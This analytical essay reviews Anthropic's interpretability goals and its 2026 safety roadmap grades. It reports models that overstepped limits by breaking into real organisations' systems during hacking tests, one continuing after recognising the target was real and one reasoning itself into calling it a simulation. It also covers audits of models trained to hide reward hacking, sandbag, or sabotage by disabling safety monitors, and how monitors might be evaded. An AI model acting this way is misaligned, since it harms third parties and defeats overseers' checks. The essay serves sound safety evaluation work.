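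Nanda's most important point is that researchers who find no signs of deception in a model may have missed them. He asked how much of a model they would need to understand to rule out deception, 90% or 99.99%. One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Another replied that no explanation had covered more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that people had studied.

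Nanda wrote the essay to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He later added a note that, on closer reading, this was stronger than what Amodei had explicitly claimed, but he stood by the rest of the essay. The correction was fair, because Amodei had said in a footnote that he did not mean to imply interpretability was the only tool for reducing risk.

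Much of Nanda's argument does not apply to the 2027 goal as worded. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe from superintelligence, whereas Amodei's goal was to detect most problems in models of the next two years or so. Nanda was also more hopeful that interpretability could show a model to be misaligned than that it could rule misalignment out. Both men could be right if, by the end of 2027, Anthropic's tools find nine in ten planted faults but still can't show that a particular model is honest. A 90% detection rate may be good enough for flattery, which developers can fix after release. It is much less reassuring for a system that could do irreversible harm, because a fault the tools miss may be the one that causes it.

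The argument does apply to the word "reliably" when Anthropic moves to a new model. Asked about probes that had detected deception with 95 to 99% accuracy, Nanda said he would be shocked if probes exceeded 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models, but that they might in a well-studied area on a well-studied model. Anthropic would have to repeat the test for each generation, because success on a 2026 model is weak evidence about its successor.

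Nanda and his team have since become more doubtful about the ambitious version. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team reported that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now picks practical tasks and measures progress on them. The team also concluded that looking inside a model is not inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour and that "All methods are flawed". Nanda told Wiblin that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. His doubt is a bigger problem for Amodei's 5-to-10-year bet than for the 2027 goal, since a tool can detect a fault without anyone understanding the whole model.

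Nanda therefore recommended combining several imperfect methods. Probes that take little compute could run all the time and, when they fire, trigger a check that takes more, such as a second model reading the chain of thought. Researchers could also use interpretability to find out whether a model passes a test only because it recognises the test, or to suggest explanations for odd behaviour, which they would then verify by other means.

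Suppose testers in the earlier example add a behavioural test with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test. If they act only when both tests raise an alarm, about 87% of the alarms they act on are real instead of 27%, but they catch only 81% of the faults instead of 90%. If they act when either test raises an alarm, they catch 99% of the faults, but only about 17% of the alarms are real. These figures depend on the two tests' mistakes being unrelated. A model that hid its intentions well enough to fool both tests would pass however the testers combined them, and nobody has enough natural cases to measure how often that would happen.

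One commenter thought Nanda's standard was too high, because developers mainly need to know whether deception is high and rising across model generations or low and falling. That trend would be easier to establish than whether a single model is honest. But alarms could also become rarer because newer models hide deception better, so developers would still need to measure the detection rate for each generation.

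If Nanda is right about the portfolio, Anthropic could use interpretability to make its models safer without ever showing that interpretability alone detects most problems. Anthropic later included a more modest aim in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as part of an alignment goal that it retired in October 2026. Interpretability was to give "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This aim is much easier to check, since Anthropic would only have to show faults that interpretability caught and behavioural tests missed.

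## What interpretability tools had detected by late 2026

When Amodei announced the 2027 goal, he could point to one experiment in which interpretability had helped people find a fault planted in a language model. Anthropic published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Researchers have since run larger tests of the same kind, and Anthropic has used the tools on the models it sells. In 2026 those models also caused real incidents because of faults that nobody had planted.

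### The experiment Amodei cited

Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a developer grades answers, and then trained it to conceal that goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the fault was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench*. Some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools, but Amodei did not claim that the tools were necessary, and he wrote that Anthropic still had to scale them up.

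Three of the four teams succeeded, but all four were searching the same model for the same fault. The 75% success rate therefore describes how often a team of experts finds that one fault, and all four teams might have missed a different one. Testing a single faulty model also cannot show how often teams would report a fault in a model that has none.

### Automated auditors

Anthropic audited the same model again in July 2025, using AI agents instead of people. Human auditors can attempt each exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few experts for meaningful statistics. Researchers can restart an agent from the same point as often as they like, with or without a particular tool, and measure the difference the tool makes.

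Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could chat with the model it was auditing, search the model's training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. The researchers concluded that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to solving the auditing exercise. In one run, the agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with ordinary testing.

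A single agent solved the exercise 13% of the time, often because it fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic cited the 42% but not the 13% in its short thread announcing the work. More attempts should help even if each agent is no better. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would find the goal about 75% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the ten. Anthropic warned that the result may not carry over to other models because it had developed the agent on the same exercise it used to test it.

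Two other agents in the same study tested behaviour. One designs a test for a behaviour that a researcher has already named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Ten is also a small sample, and a method that finds only half of all such behaviours would find at least 7 of 10 about 17% of the time.

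The difference between 88% and 13% is partly because the investigator had a harder task, since the model it examined was concealing its fault. Unlike the investigator, the agent that designed tests was also looking for a known fault.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (February 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, compares internal tools with behavioural ones on a larger scale. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. One version flattered every user, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third cheated on impossible programming problems and presented the result as a complete solution.

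They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, once with a milder method and once with a stronger one. This gave four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated every model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

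| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Many reply openings, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering (an internal tool) | 22.3% |
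| Average of all five internal tools | About 35% |

The last figure is an estimate from the changes *AuditBench* gives for each of the four groups of models. The five internal tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. An activation oracle is a second model trained to describe activations in words. Steering adds a direction to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour, here honesty or confessing.

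These tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, with the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On both groups with the stronger training, it fell by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Across the four groups, the gains and losses almost cancel out.

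Honesty steering accounts for much of the poor average because it made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then pursued these false leads. The other four internal tools together raised the success rate by about three points, compared with 16 to 22 points for the three best behavioural tools.

Sparse autoencoders did help the agent find one planted behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. Among the models trained on documents, with the milder training against confession, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It found it in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the behavioural tools. In another case, a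 model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped, but making the model write the user's next message exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

The agent caused some of the failures. In the model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools, and the researchers thought better agents might also narrow the gap between tools.

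Narrow training leaves traces that may make the models easier to audit, so the study could overstate how well the tools work. However, the researchers thought they could have gotten better results by adapting the tools further. All the main results come from versions of one model, so they may not hold for others.

The agent did worst on models trained on conversations and then strongly trained not to confess. Of the 56 models, these most closely resemble one that hides its faults well. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded with them only 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

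Internal evidence looks more useful in other experiments. *AuditBench* describes a 2025 exercise in which testers who could only observe behaviour failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed. It also describes an agent that compared a model's activations before and after further training, and inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. A developer always has the earlier version of its own model, so it could use this method. But training a commercial model changes many things at once, so the comparison would probably be much harder to interpret.

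### Telling saboteurs from sound models

Most of these exercises included no sound models, so they could not measure false alarms. An exception was *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026), which tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. The team trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor while claiming to repair it. Two other versions had no such training. Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to say which models had been trained to sabotage.

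Bowman identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each sound model. The audit relied on the models' behaviour. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 starting instructions, and Bowman read those with the most worrying scores.

On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but lost that evidence when it averaged thousands of scores and wrote its summary. All five models also behaved worse than the commercial Claude model, so the saboteurs did not stand out. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent would have succeeded alone if the non-saboteurs had behaved as well as the commercial model.

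The experiment is reassuring about saboteurs that make no effort to hide, but it is too small to give useful rates. The audit found all three faulty models and raised no false alarms on the two sound ones. From this, the researchers can claim only, with 95% confidence for each figure, that the audit finds more than about 37% of such saboteurs and that its false-alarm rate is below about 78%. They also said that future tests should use saboteurs trained to hide or able to notice when they are being tested. Interpretability might add most for those models, which this audit did not include.

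### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising harmful user requests. A simple linear probe trained directly on the model's activations did nearly perfectly, even on types of request absent from its training data. Probes built on sparse-autoencoder features did worse, most clearly on the unfamiliar requests. The team then gave sparse-autoencoder research lower priority, months before it announced its wider change of direction in December.

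The result counts against the idea that a developer must map a model's concepts before detecting a fault. It does not make internal evidence useless, since a linear probe also reads activations. But feature maps were supposed to be better than probes at revealing problems that nobody had thought to look for. *AuditBench* tests this by starting its agent without hints, and sparse autoencoders also gave little benefit there on any of the four groups of models.

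Disagreement between feature maps of the same model makes detection harder. If two teams each train a sparse autoencoder on one model, and only the first team's map has a feature labeled "deception", then whether the model sets off an alarm depends on which map the developer uses. The feature may still be useful if the developer treats it as a detector and measures how often it fires on models with known faults and on sound ones.

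*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, took a different approach. It describes a part of Claude's internal activity, called the J-space, where the model holds ideas that it can put into words and reason with. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can recall its capital, currency or continent. Anthropic reported that when the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

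If a model needs the J-space to plan a deception, a monitor might watch only that space instead of a billion or more separate concepts. However, Anthropic also found that most of what a model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space, so a habit such as flattery or a slight political bias might never appear in it. Monitoring the J-space could become a good way to detect deliberate plotting, but researchers would still have to measure its detection and false-alarm rates, and a model might learn to plan outside it.

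### Internal evidence in Anthropic's case for its own models

Much of what Anthropic discovered in its 2025 alignment audit of Claude Opus 4 came from conversation. Its red-teaming agent found behaviours that were included in the system card, such as the "spiritual bliss" state into which some conversations drifted. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic assessed in April 2026, has a section on white-box analyses, which examine the model's internals. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, describes this section as following tests of whether the model can evade safeguards and whether it favours its own work.

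Favouritism could bias any automated audit in which Anthropic uses Claude models to judge other Claude models. To test for it, researchers told a model that Claude had written a transcript and checked whether the model rated the transcript higher. Claude Haiku 4.5, the investigator in *AuditBench*, showed measurable favouritism. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, so they are probably usable as judges in this respect. The test did not measure whether they share blind spots with the models they judge.

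Anthropic has given interpretability a modest place in its formal arguments about risk. In one risk report, it makes three claims about a model. The first concerns what to expect based on training and experience with earlier models. The second is that the alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals, and the third is that the model could not have undermined that assessment. Anthropic lists interpretability under the third claim as "exploratory" work, alongside tests of whether the model's written reasoning is faithful, whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and how model organisms fare.

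It is sensible to use interpretability to supplement behavioural tests, which provide most of the evidence that a model is sound. Internal evidence helps to show that the model wasn't behaving well just because it was being tested. Neel Nanda had recommended something similar. But a company that relied on interpretability to detect most problems would presumably not call it exploratory. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview also separately examines whether the model can reason opaquely and keep secrets. If newer models become better at both, developers will have to rely more on internal evidence to argue that a model is sound.

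Outsiders have had little chance to test this evidence. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. A reviewer with only a company's description of its tools can judge whether the reasoning is sound, but not whether the tools work. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expected different terms for future reviews because Anthropic had since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

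### How the 2026 test incidents came to light

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests.

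Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing records of its test runs, not through interpretability or a pre-release audit. It began looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs. It began on 23 July and by the next day had found all three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic had reached only two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

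In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour it was available. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

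A fourth incident came to light in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to outside systems during a test in January. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the case emerged while Anthropic was assembling material for METR. Anthropic's first search had missed it because that search left out some transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a filter that looked for internet addresses picked out 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts, which Claude then read.

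On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that in this case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

Another company's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search text records, where it found the four cases in its own tests. Anthropic used interpretability afterwards, together with its own models, to work out what had happened. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it was also naming two alignment issues: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when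 that could cause harm. Its September assessment found both, at varying levels of severity, across the four incidents.

Mythos 5 is the clearest case of biased reasoning. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar on the systems read 2026. Its written reasoning doesn't show whether it was sincerely mistaken or was finding an excuse to continue. Evidence from the model's internals might help decide between the two, which its behaviour had not done. For Opus 4.7, the written reasoning was enough, because the model stated that the system was real and continued.

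Any automated monitor, including one based on interpretability, would have had great difficulty detecting these incidents as they happened. Only 6 of the 141,006 runs in the first review caused the three incidents. A monitor that caught 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones would have raised about 7,050 false alarms to catch five or six real cases. For half its alarms to be real, it could flag only about one harmless run in 26,000. The two-stage search is practical because a quick filter reduces the number of transcripts that need close reading. Interpretability tools could be used in either stage, but a simple search for internet addresses was a good first filter here.

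Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This is far more access than METR had for its review of the August risk report.

### What the published results cannot settle

*AuditBench* is the largest of these tests, but it is much too small to show success on the more natural readings of "reliably detect most". It has four models for each kind of behaviour, so even a perfect score would not show that a tool finds half the cases of that kind. To show a 90% detection rate for each of the 14 kinds, researchers would need 406 independently trained faulty models, even if the tool missed none.

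The weakest reading requires only that the tools find more than half of all faults. On these models, an agent using the average internal tool succeeded in about 35% of runs, with ten guesses per run. The agent could also chat with the models, so some of that success came from behavioural testing. A team of human experts, or a stronger agent, would probably do better, as the March 2025 experiment suggests.

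No one appears to have published a false-alarm rate for an interpretability tool across a set of sound frontier models, or a measure of how detection falls as a planted fault becomes rarer or subtler. For Anthropic's commercial models, the missing number is the share of known problems that internal evidence exposed and behavioural tests had missed. That number would settle whether Anthropic met its goal, on the reading that best fits the company's own account of what interpretability is for.

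Coverage is also a problem. The examples in Amodei's list of what a "brain scan" should find don't include biased reasoning or recklessness, although the list was open-ended. They do include lying and seeking power, but Anthropic saw no evidence in the July incidents that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. A tool that detected deception perfectly might have passed all three models. Anthropic could start by publishing what its internal tools had flagged in Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 before those runs, even if they flagged nothing.

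## Anthropic's dated safety goals of 2026 and how they were graded

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 24 February with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It has published its own grades for the roadmap's goals, with reasons whenever it moved a date or dropped a goal. By late November, it counted six of the twelve dated goals as complete and had retired one, the only one on alignment. Anthropic has not explained how it will grade its larger interpretability goal for 2027.

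### From a pledge to a roadmap

Earlier versions of the policy used if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards in place. Anthropic says these rules sped up its own work. It calls this effect a "forcing function", because a public requirement makes people across the company treat the same job as urgent. To comply, it built classifiers (models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), and in May 2025 it activated a full set of stronger protections.

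The rules needed a clear line between safe and dangerous models, and Anthropic could not find one. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Evidence like this was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act, and Anthropic thought it could not achieve the most demanding safeguards without them. It quoted a report in which the research organisation RAND calls the highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". It also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

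Another reason, in GovAI's summary, was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to pause.

These are good reasons to drop a pledge to pause, but they don't explain why missing the new goals should carry no penalty. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's safety goals, which it could do regardless of what its rivals did.

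The roadmap is public, like the old policy, but carries no threat of a pause. Many of its goals need people from different departments to work together, and Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will get them to do so. It also hopes other developers will publish their own goals. The public version has redactions, but all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, see the full text. Anthropic may change the goals, but it promises to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious in cases where it "simply can't execute".

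Most of the target dates fall before or soon after the start of 2027. Anthropic thinks it is plausible that its systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development and AI. It expected to have met most of its goals by then.

### The alignment goal

Anthropic set the goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution" for 1 October 2026. It promised to keep the public constitution consistent with the one it uses internally, and to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for egregious conflicts with the constitution. It also promised to run an alignment assessment before releasing any significantly more capable model. The assessment would use both interpretability and other methods, with interpretability providing "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic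 would also thoroughly red-team its alignment arguments, meaning it would look for flaws in its own case that a model is sound. It expected to do this by testing whether its assessment could catch models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the goals it has finished or changed, records that the company had high confidence in the parts of the assessment that did not involve interpretability. It had moderate confidence in the interpretability parts, because there might not be enough time to study a new model's internals before its release.

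On 19 October, eighteen days after the deadline, Anthropic reported its results and retired the goal. The grades in the table's last column are based on how well the results Anthropic reported match the goal's original wording.

| What Anthropic promised | Its confidence | What it reported | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Moderate | It had done so | Met |
| Check a sample of training data and rewards | Moderate | It ran the check at first but no longer does so routinely | Partly met |
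| Run systematic alignment assessments | High | It measures agreement with the constitution in every model it assesses | Met |
| Get "meaningful signal" from interpretability | Moderate | Interpretability evidence appears in all recent system cards | Not shown |
| Thoroughly red-team its alignment arguments | High | It did some, "not as extensively as we had intended" | Missed |

Outsiders cannot fully check that the constitution is up to date, because they see only the public text. Anthropic allows itself 90 days to publish an update. That period originally began with any relevant internal update, but in July Anthropic changed the start to the day it deploys a model trained on the new text, inside or outside the company. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it gives the company longer to publish if it revises the constitution well before deploying a model trained on the revision.

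Anthropic stopped routinely checking its training data because the check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. When it later repeated the check on a sample of data, it again found nothing. Stopping is reasonable if the check works, but the check may be insensitive, and Anthropic does not report testing it by planting bad examples in the data. The check also covered only egregious conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so it might miss rewards that gradually teach a model to finish a task regardless of the consequences. The company had already named recklessness as an alignment issue in its models, and on 30 November it was strengthening its training environments and data to improve alignment, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*.

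Anthropic's interpretability promise was about what the tools would add, but in October the company reported only that it was using them. Evidence from a model's internals can appear in a system card even if it only confirms what behavioural tests had already found. To meet the wording of the promise, Anthropic would have to identify a fault it found or a conclusion it changed because of that evidence, and it gave no example in its update. Researchers can test whether internal evidence adds anything, as Anthropic staff helped to do in *AuditBench*, where the internal tools added almost nothing on average. Anthropic does seem to have solved the timing problem it worried about, if the evidence now appears in every recent system card.

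Red-teaming is the clearest miss, and Anthropic had high confidence in that part of the goal. In February the company said it had done several limited exercises and would need more before it could call the work thorough. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on this work in claiming that severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in its models. One of the report's four arguments is Anthropic's experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models. By itself, that argument shows only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", and more red-teaming might have strengthened or weakened it.

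### Retired without a successor

Anthropic listed the goal as retired, not as completed or missed. It wanted time to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment and said it would publish more about its thinking, but gave no date. It could have kept the red-teaming clause and moved the deadline, as it had for a security goal in May.

It is hard to tell whether retiring the goal broke Anthropic's rule against weakening goals it can't achieve. The company had fallen short on red-teaming, but it had also decided that the training-data check wasn't useful, and outsiders cannot know how much each reason influenced the decision. Anthropic's next Risk Report should have to explain the change, because every Risk Report must cover changes to the roadmap. That report is due by February 2027 if Anthropic keeps to its limit of six months between reports.

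By 24 November, the roadmap still had no dated alignment goal. Anthropic promises, at a minimum, to keep updating the public constitution within 90 days. The roadmap still lists "systematic alignment audits" among the things Anthropic expects to be doing by the time AI can automate large-scale research. The policy that took effect in February has a similar entry, covering interpretability and red-teaming, in its plans for that stage. But according to a footnote, those plans only summarise commitments made elsewhere, so the entry does not replace the retired goal.

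On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including alignment, and had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur's report mentions no new alignment goal with a date.

In October the company also publicised its Public Benefit Report, whose first pillar is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". Davis's column *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* calls this a "particularly bold objective" and gives no date for it. It also quotes Evan Hubinger, a team lead at Anthropic, who wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic therefore has a very broad aim for alignment and much current work on it, but no public milestone between the two.

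### How the other goals turned out

The table gives the position in late November 2026.

| Goal | Original date | Changed date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot R&D" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Complete by 2 April |
| Internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Complete on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Moonshot Phase 1: plan for a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
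| Policy roadmap | 1 July 2026 | None | Anthropic counted it as met on 8 July |
| Prototype of provable inference | 30 September 2026 | None | Complete |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | None | Retired on 19 October |
| Internal red-teaming better than the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | None | Complete on 6 October 2026 |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open |
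| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None | Open |
| "Leveling up across the board" in security | 1 July 2027 | None | Open |

#### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming is the roadmap's clearest success. Anthropic wanted an internal way of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants together, but had only moderate confidence in reaching this goal because it was a research problem. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. In 24 comparisons, covering eight bounty questions on three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took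 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

The margin is convincing, but the evidence has limits. The 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they are not 24 independent tests. The goal covered chemical as well as biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic described covered only biological weapons. Anthropic had also said it would judge whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which could include how many different jailbreaks people found as well as how good the best one was. Anthropic made the judgement itself and has promised a more detailed account.

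#### Security and data retention

Phase 1 of the secure research environment was an inventory of the components Anthropic would need to work under extreme security, such as isolated networks, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the May deadline, Anthropic postponed the deadline to the end of September to free resources for its broader security improvements. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next one or two years. In October it reported that it had made the inventory and built prototype environments to test how much the restrictions would slow work down, but had not focused on the corresponding physical security controls.

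The delay looks defensible because Anthropic announced it before the deadline, gave a reason, and met the new date for most of the work. By the end of November it had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, although Mathur does not link them to this project.

Provable inference is a way to sign a model's outputs so that Anthropic can check which version of the model produced them. This would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered or replaced the model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which has exposed one rare, harmless fault.

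The data-retention goal concerned customers whose data Anthropic agrees not to keep, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised to finish an internal report by 1 April and, within six weeks of finishing it, to announce either a new goal or that there would be none. It finished the report three days early and announced in May that it would not set a new goal, saying that other internal processes would create enough pressure. This met the literal terms of its promise. Anthropic says it is still working on a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, but it has given no public date for results.

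### Which goals an outsider could grade

The red-teaming goal was easier to grade than the alignment goal because Anthropic had chosen the bug bounty in advance as the standard to beat, though it hadn't settled every detail of the comparison. Most of the alignment goal described activities, such as incorporating interpretability and thoroughly testing arguments. These had no obvious finishing point, so Anthropic could do a fair amount of them and still leave open whether it had succeeded.

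Goals to produce something, such as a report or a prototype, are easier to judge than goals to carry out an activity, but meeting them may not show much. Anthropic was highly confident that it would finish its data-retention report, but the report is internal, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of its quality.

Better wording would have solved only part of the problem for alignment. It is clear whether a jailbreak gets past a classifier, and the bounty gave Anthropic human results to compare with, but nobody has an equivalent record of the hidden faults in commercial models. Anthropic could have used planted faults instead, for example by promising that auditors with interpretability tools would find at least 20% more of them than auditors without the tools. That would not show how well the tools work on natural faults, but it would be clear whether Anthropic had met the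 target.

Several of the open goals have similar weaknesses. Anthropic wants "effective" attack investigations with "minimal or no human involvement". Outsiders could grade this only if Anthropic published how often people had to step in and how often the conclusions were right. It also wants "comprehensive" records of AI development, but it is hard to know what is missing from them. Anthropic already had this problem when its first search for models that had broken into real systems left out some transcripts and missed a case.

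Anthropic plans to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It can count the completed items, but outsiders may find this hard because the public roadmap has redactions. The list also grew in October, when the company added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security. Mathur reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, but that figure does not show how much of the list is done.

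The pace-of-development goal will be easy to meet because Anthropic can satisfy it by publishing either a proposal or its reasons for not publishing one. The goal on embedded evaluators is more demanding and covers questions such as how to fund them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Dario Amodei called for legislation on both subjects in his essay of 30 November, but Anthropic had not marked either goal as complete.

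### The critics' view

Soon after the new policy came out, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "This is a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He accepted that a company can have both firm commitments and aspirational goals, but he thought Anthropic had kept only the aspirations. The policy asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and he pointed out that Anthropic decides what counts as one. He found some good details in the roadmap but thought it was mostly very high-level.

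His deeper objection was that meeting the goals would not make Anthropic ready for AI that automates AI research. Better records, security and red-teaming protect against theft, misuse and known kinds of bad behaviour, but they help much less with a system that rapidly becomes more capable than the people overseeing it. He saw "highly unwarranted optimism" in a plan that depends so heavily on the constitutional approach to alignment working. If he is right, meeting every goal on the roadmap would still be weak evidence that Anthropic can handle the main danger.

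Mowshowitz also pointed out that the policy makes no promise to delay in the situation he thought most likely, where a strong competitor has weaker safety measures. Anthropic says it will delay if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. In an earlier post on version 3.0, he reported that many outsiders who followed the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments.

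GovAI's researchers were also rather negative at first but became more positive after studying the policy. They thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep a pledge it would not follow, and that concrete near-term goals make its progress easier to judge. They still warned that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". The October update partly supports both the praise and the warning. Anthropic disclosed a shortfall that outsiders probably could not have found, but it also chose to call the goal retired.

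In April, Anthropic clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei wrote in his November essay that he believes AI can be built safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The delay to the next model is some evidence that the company will slow down without a binding pledge. Amodei described the delay as a move to a higher safety standard, not a response to an incident.

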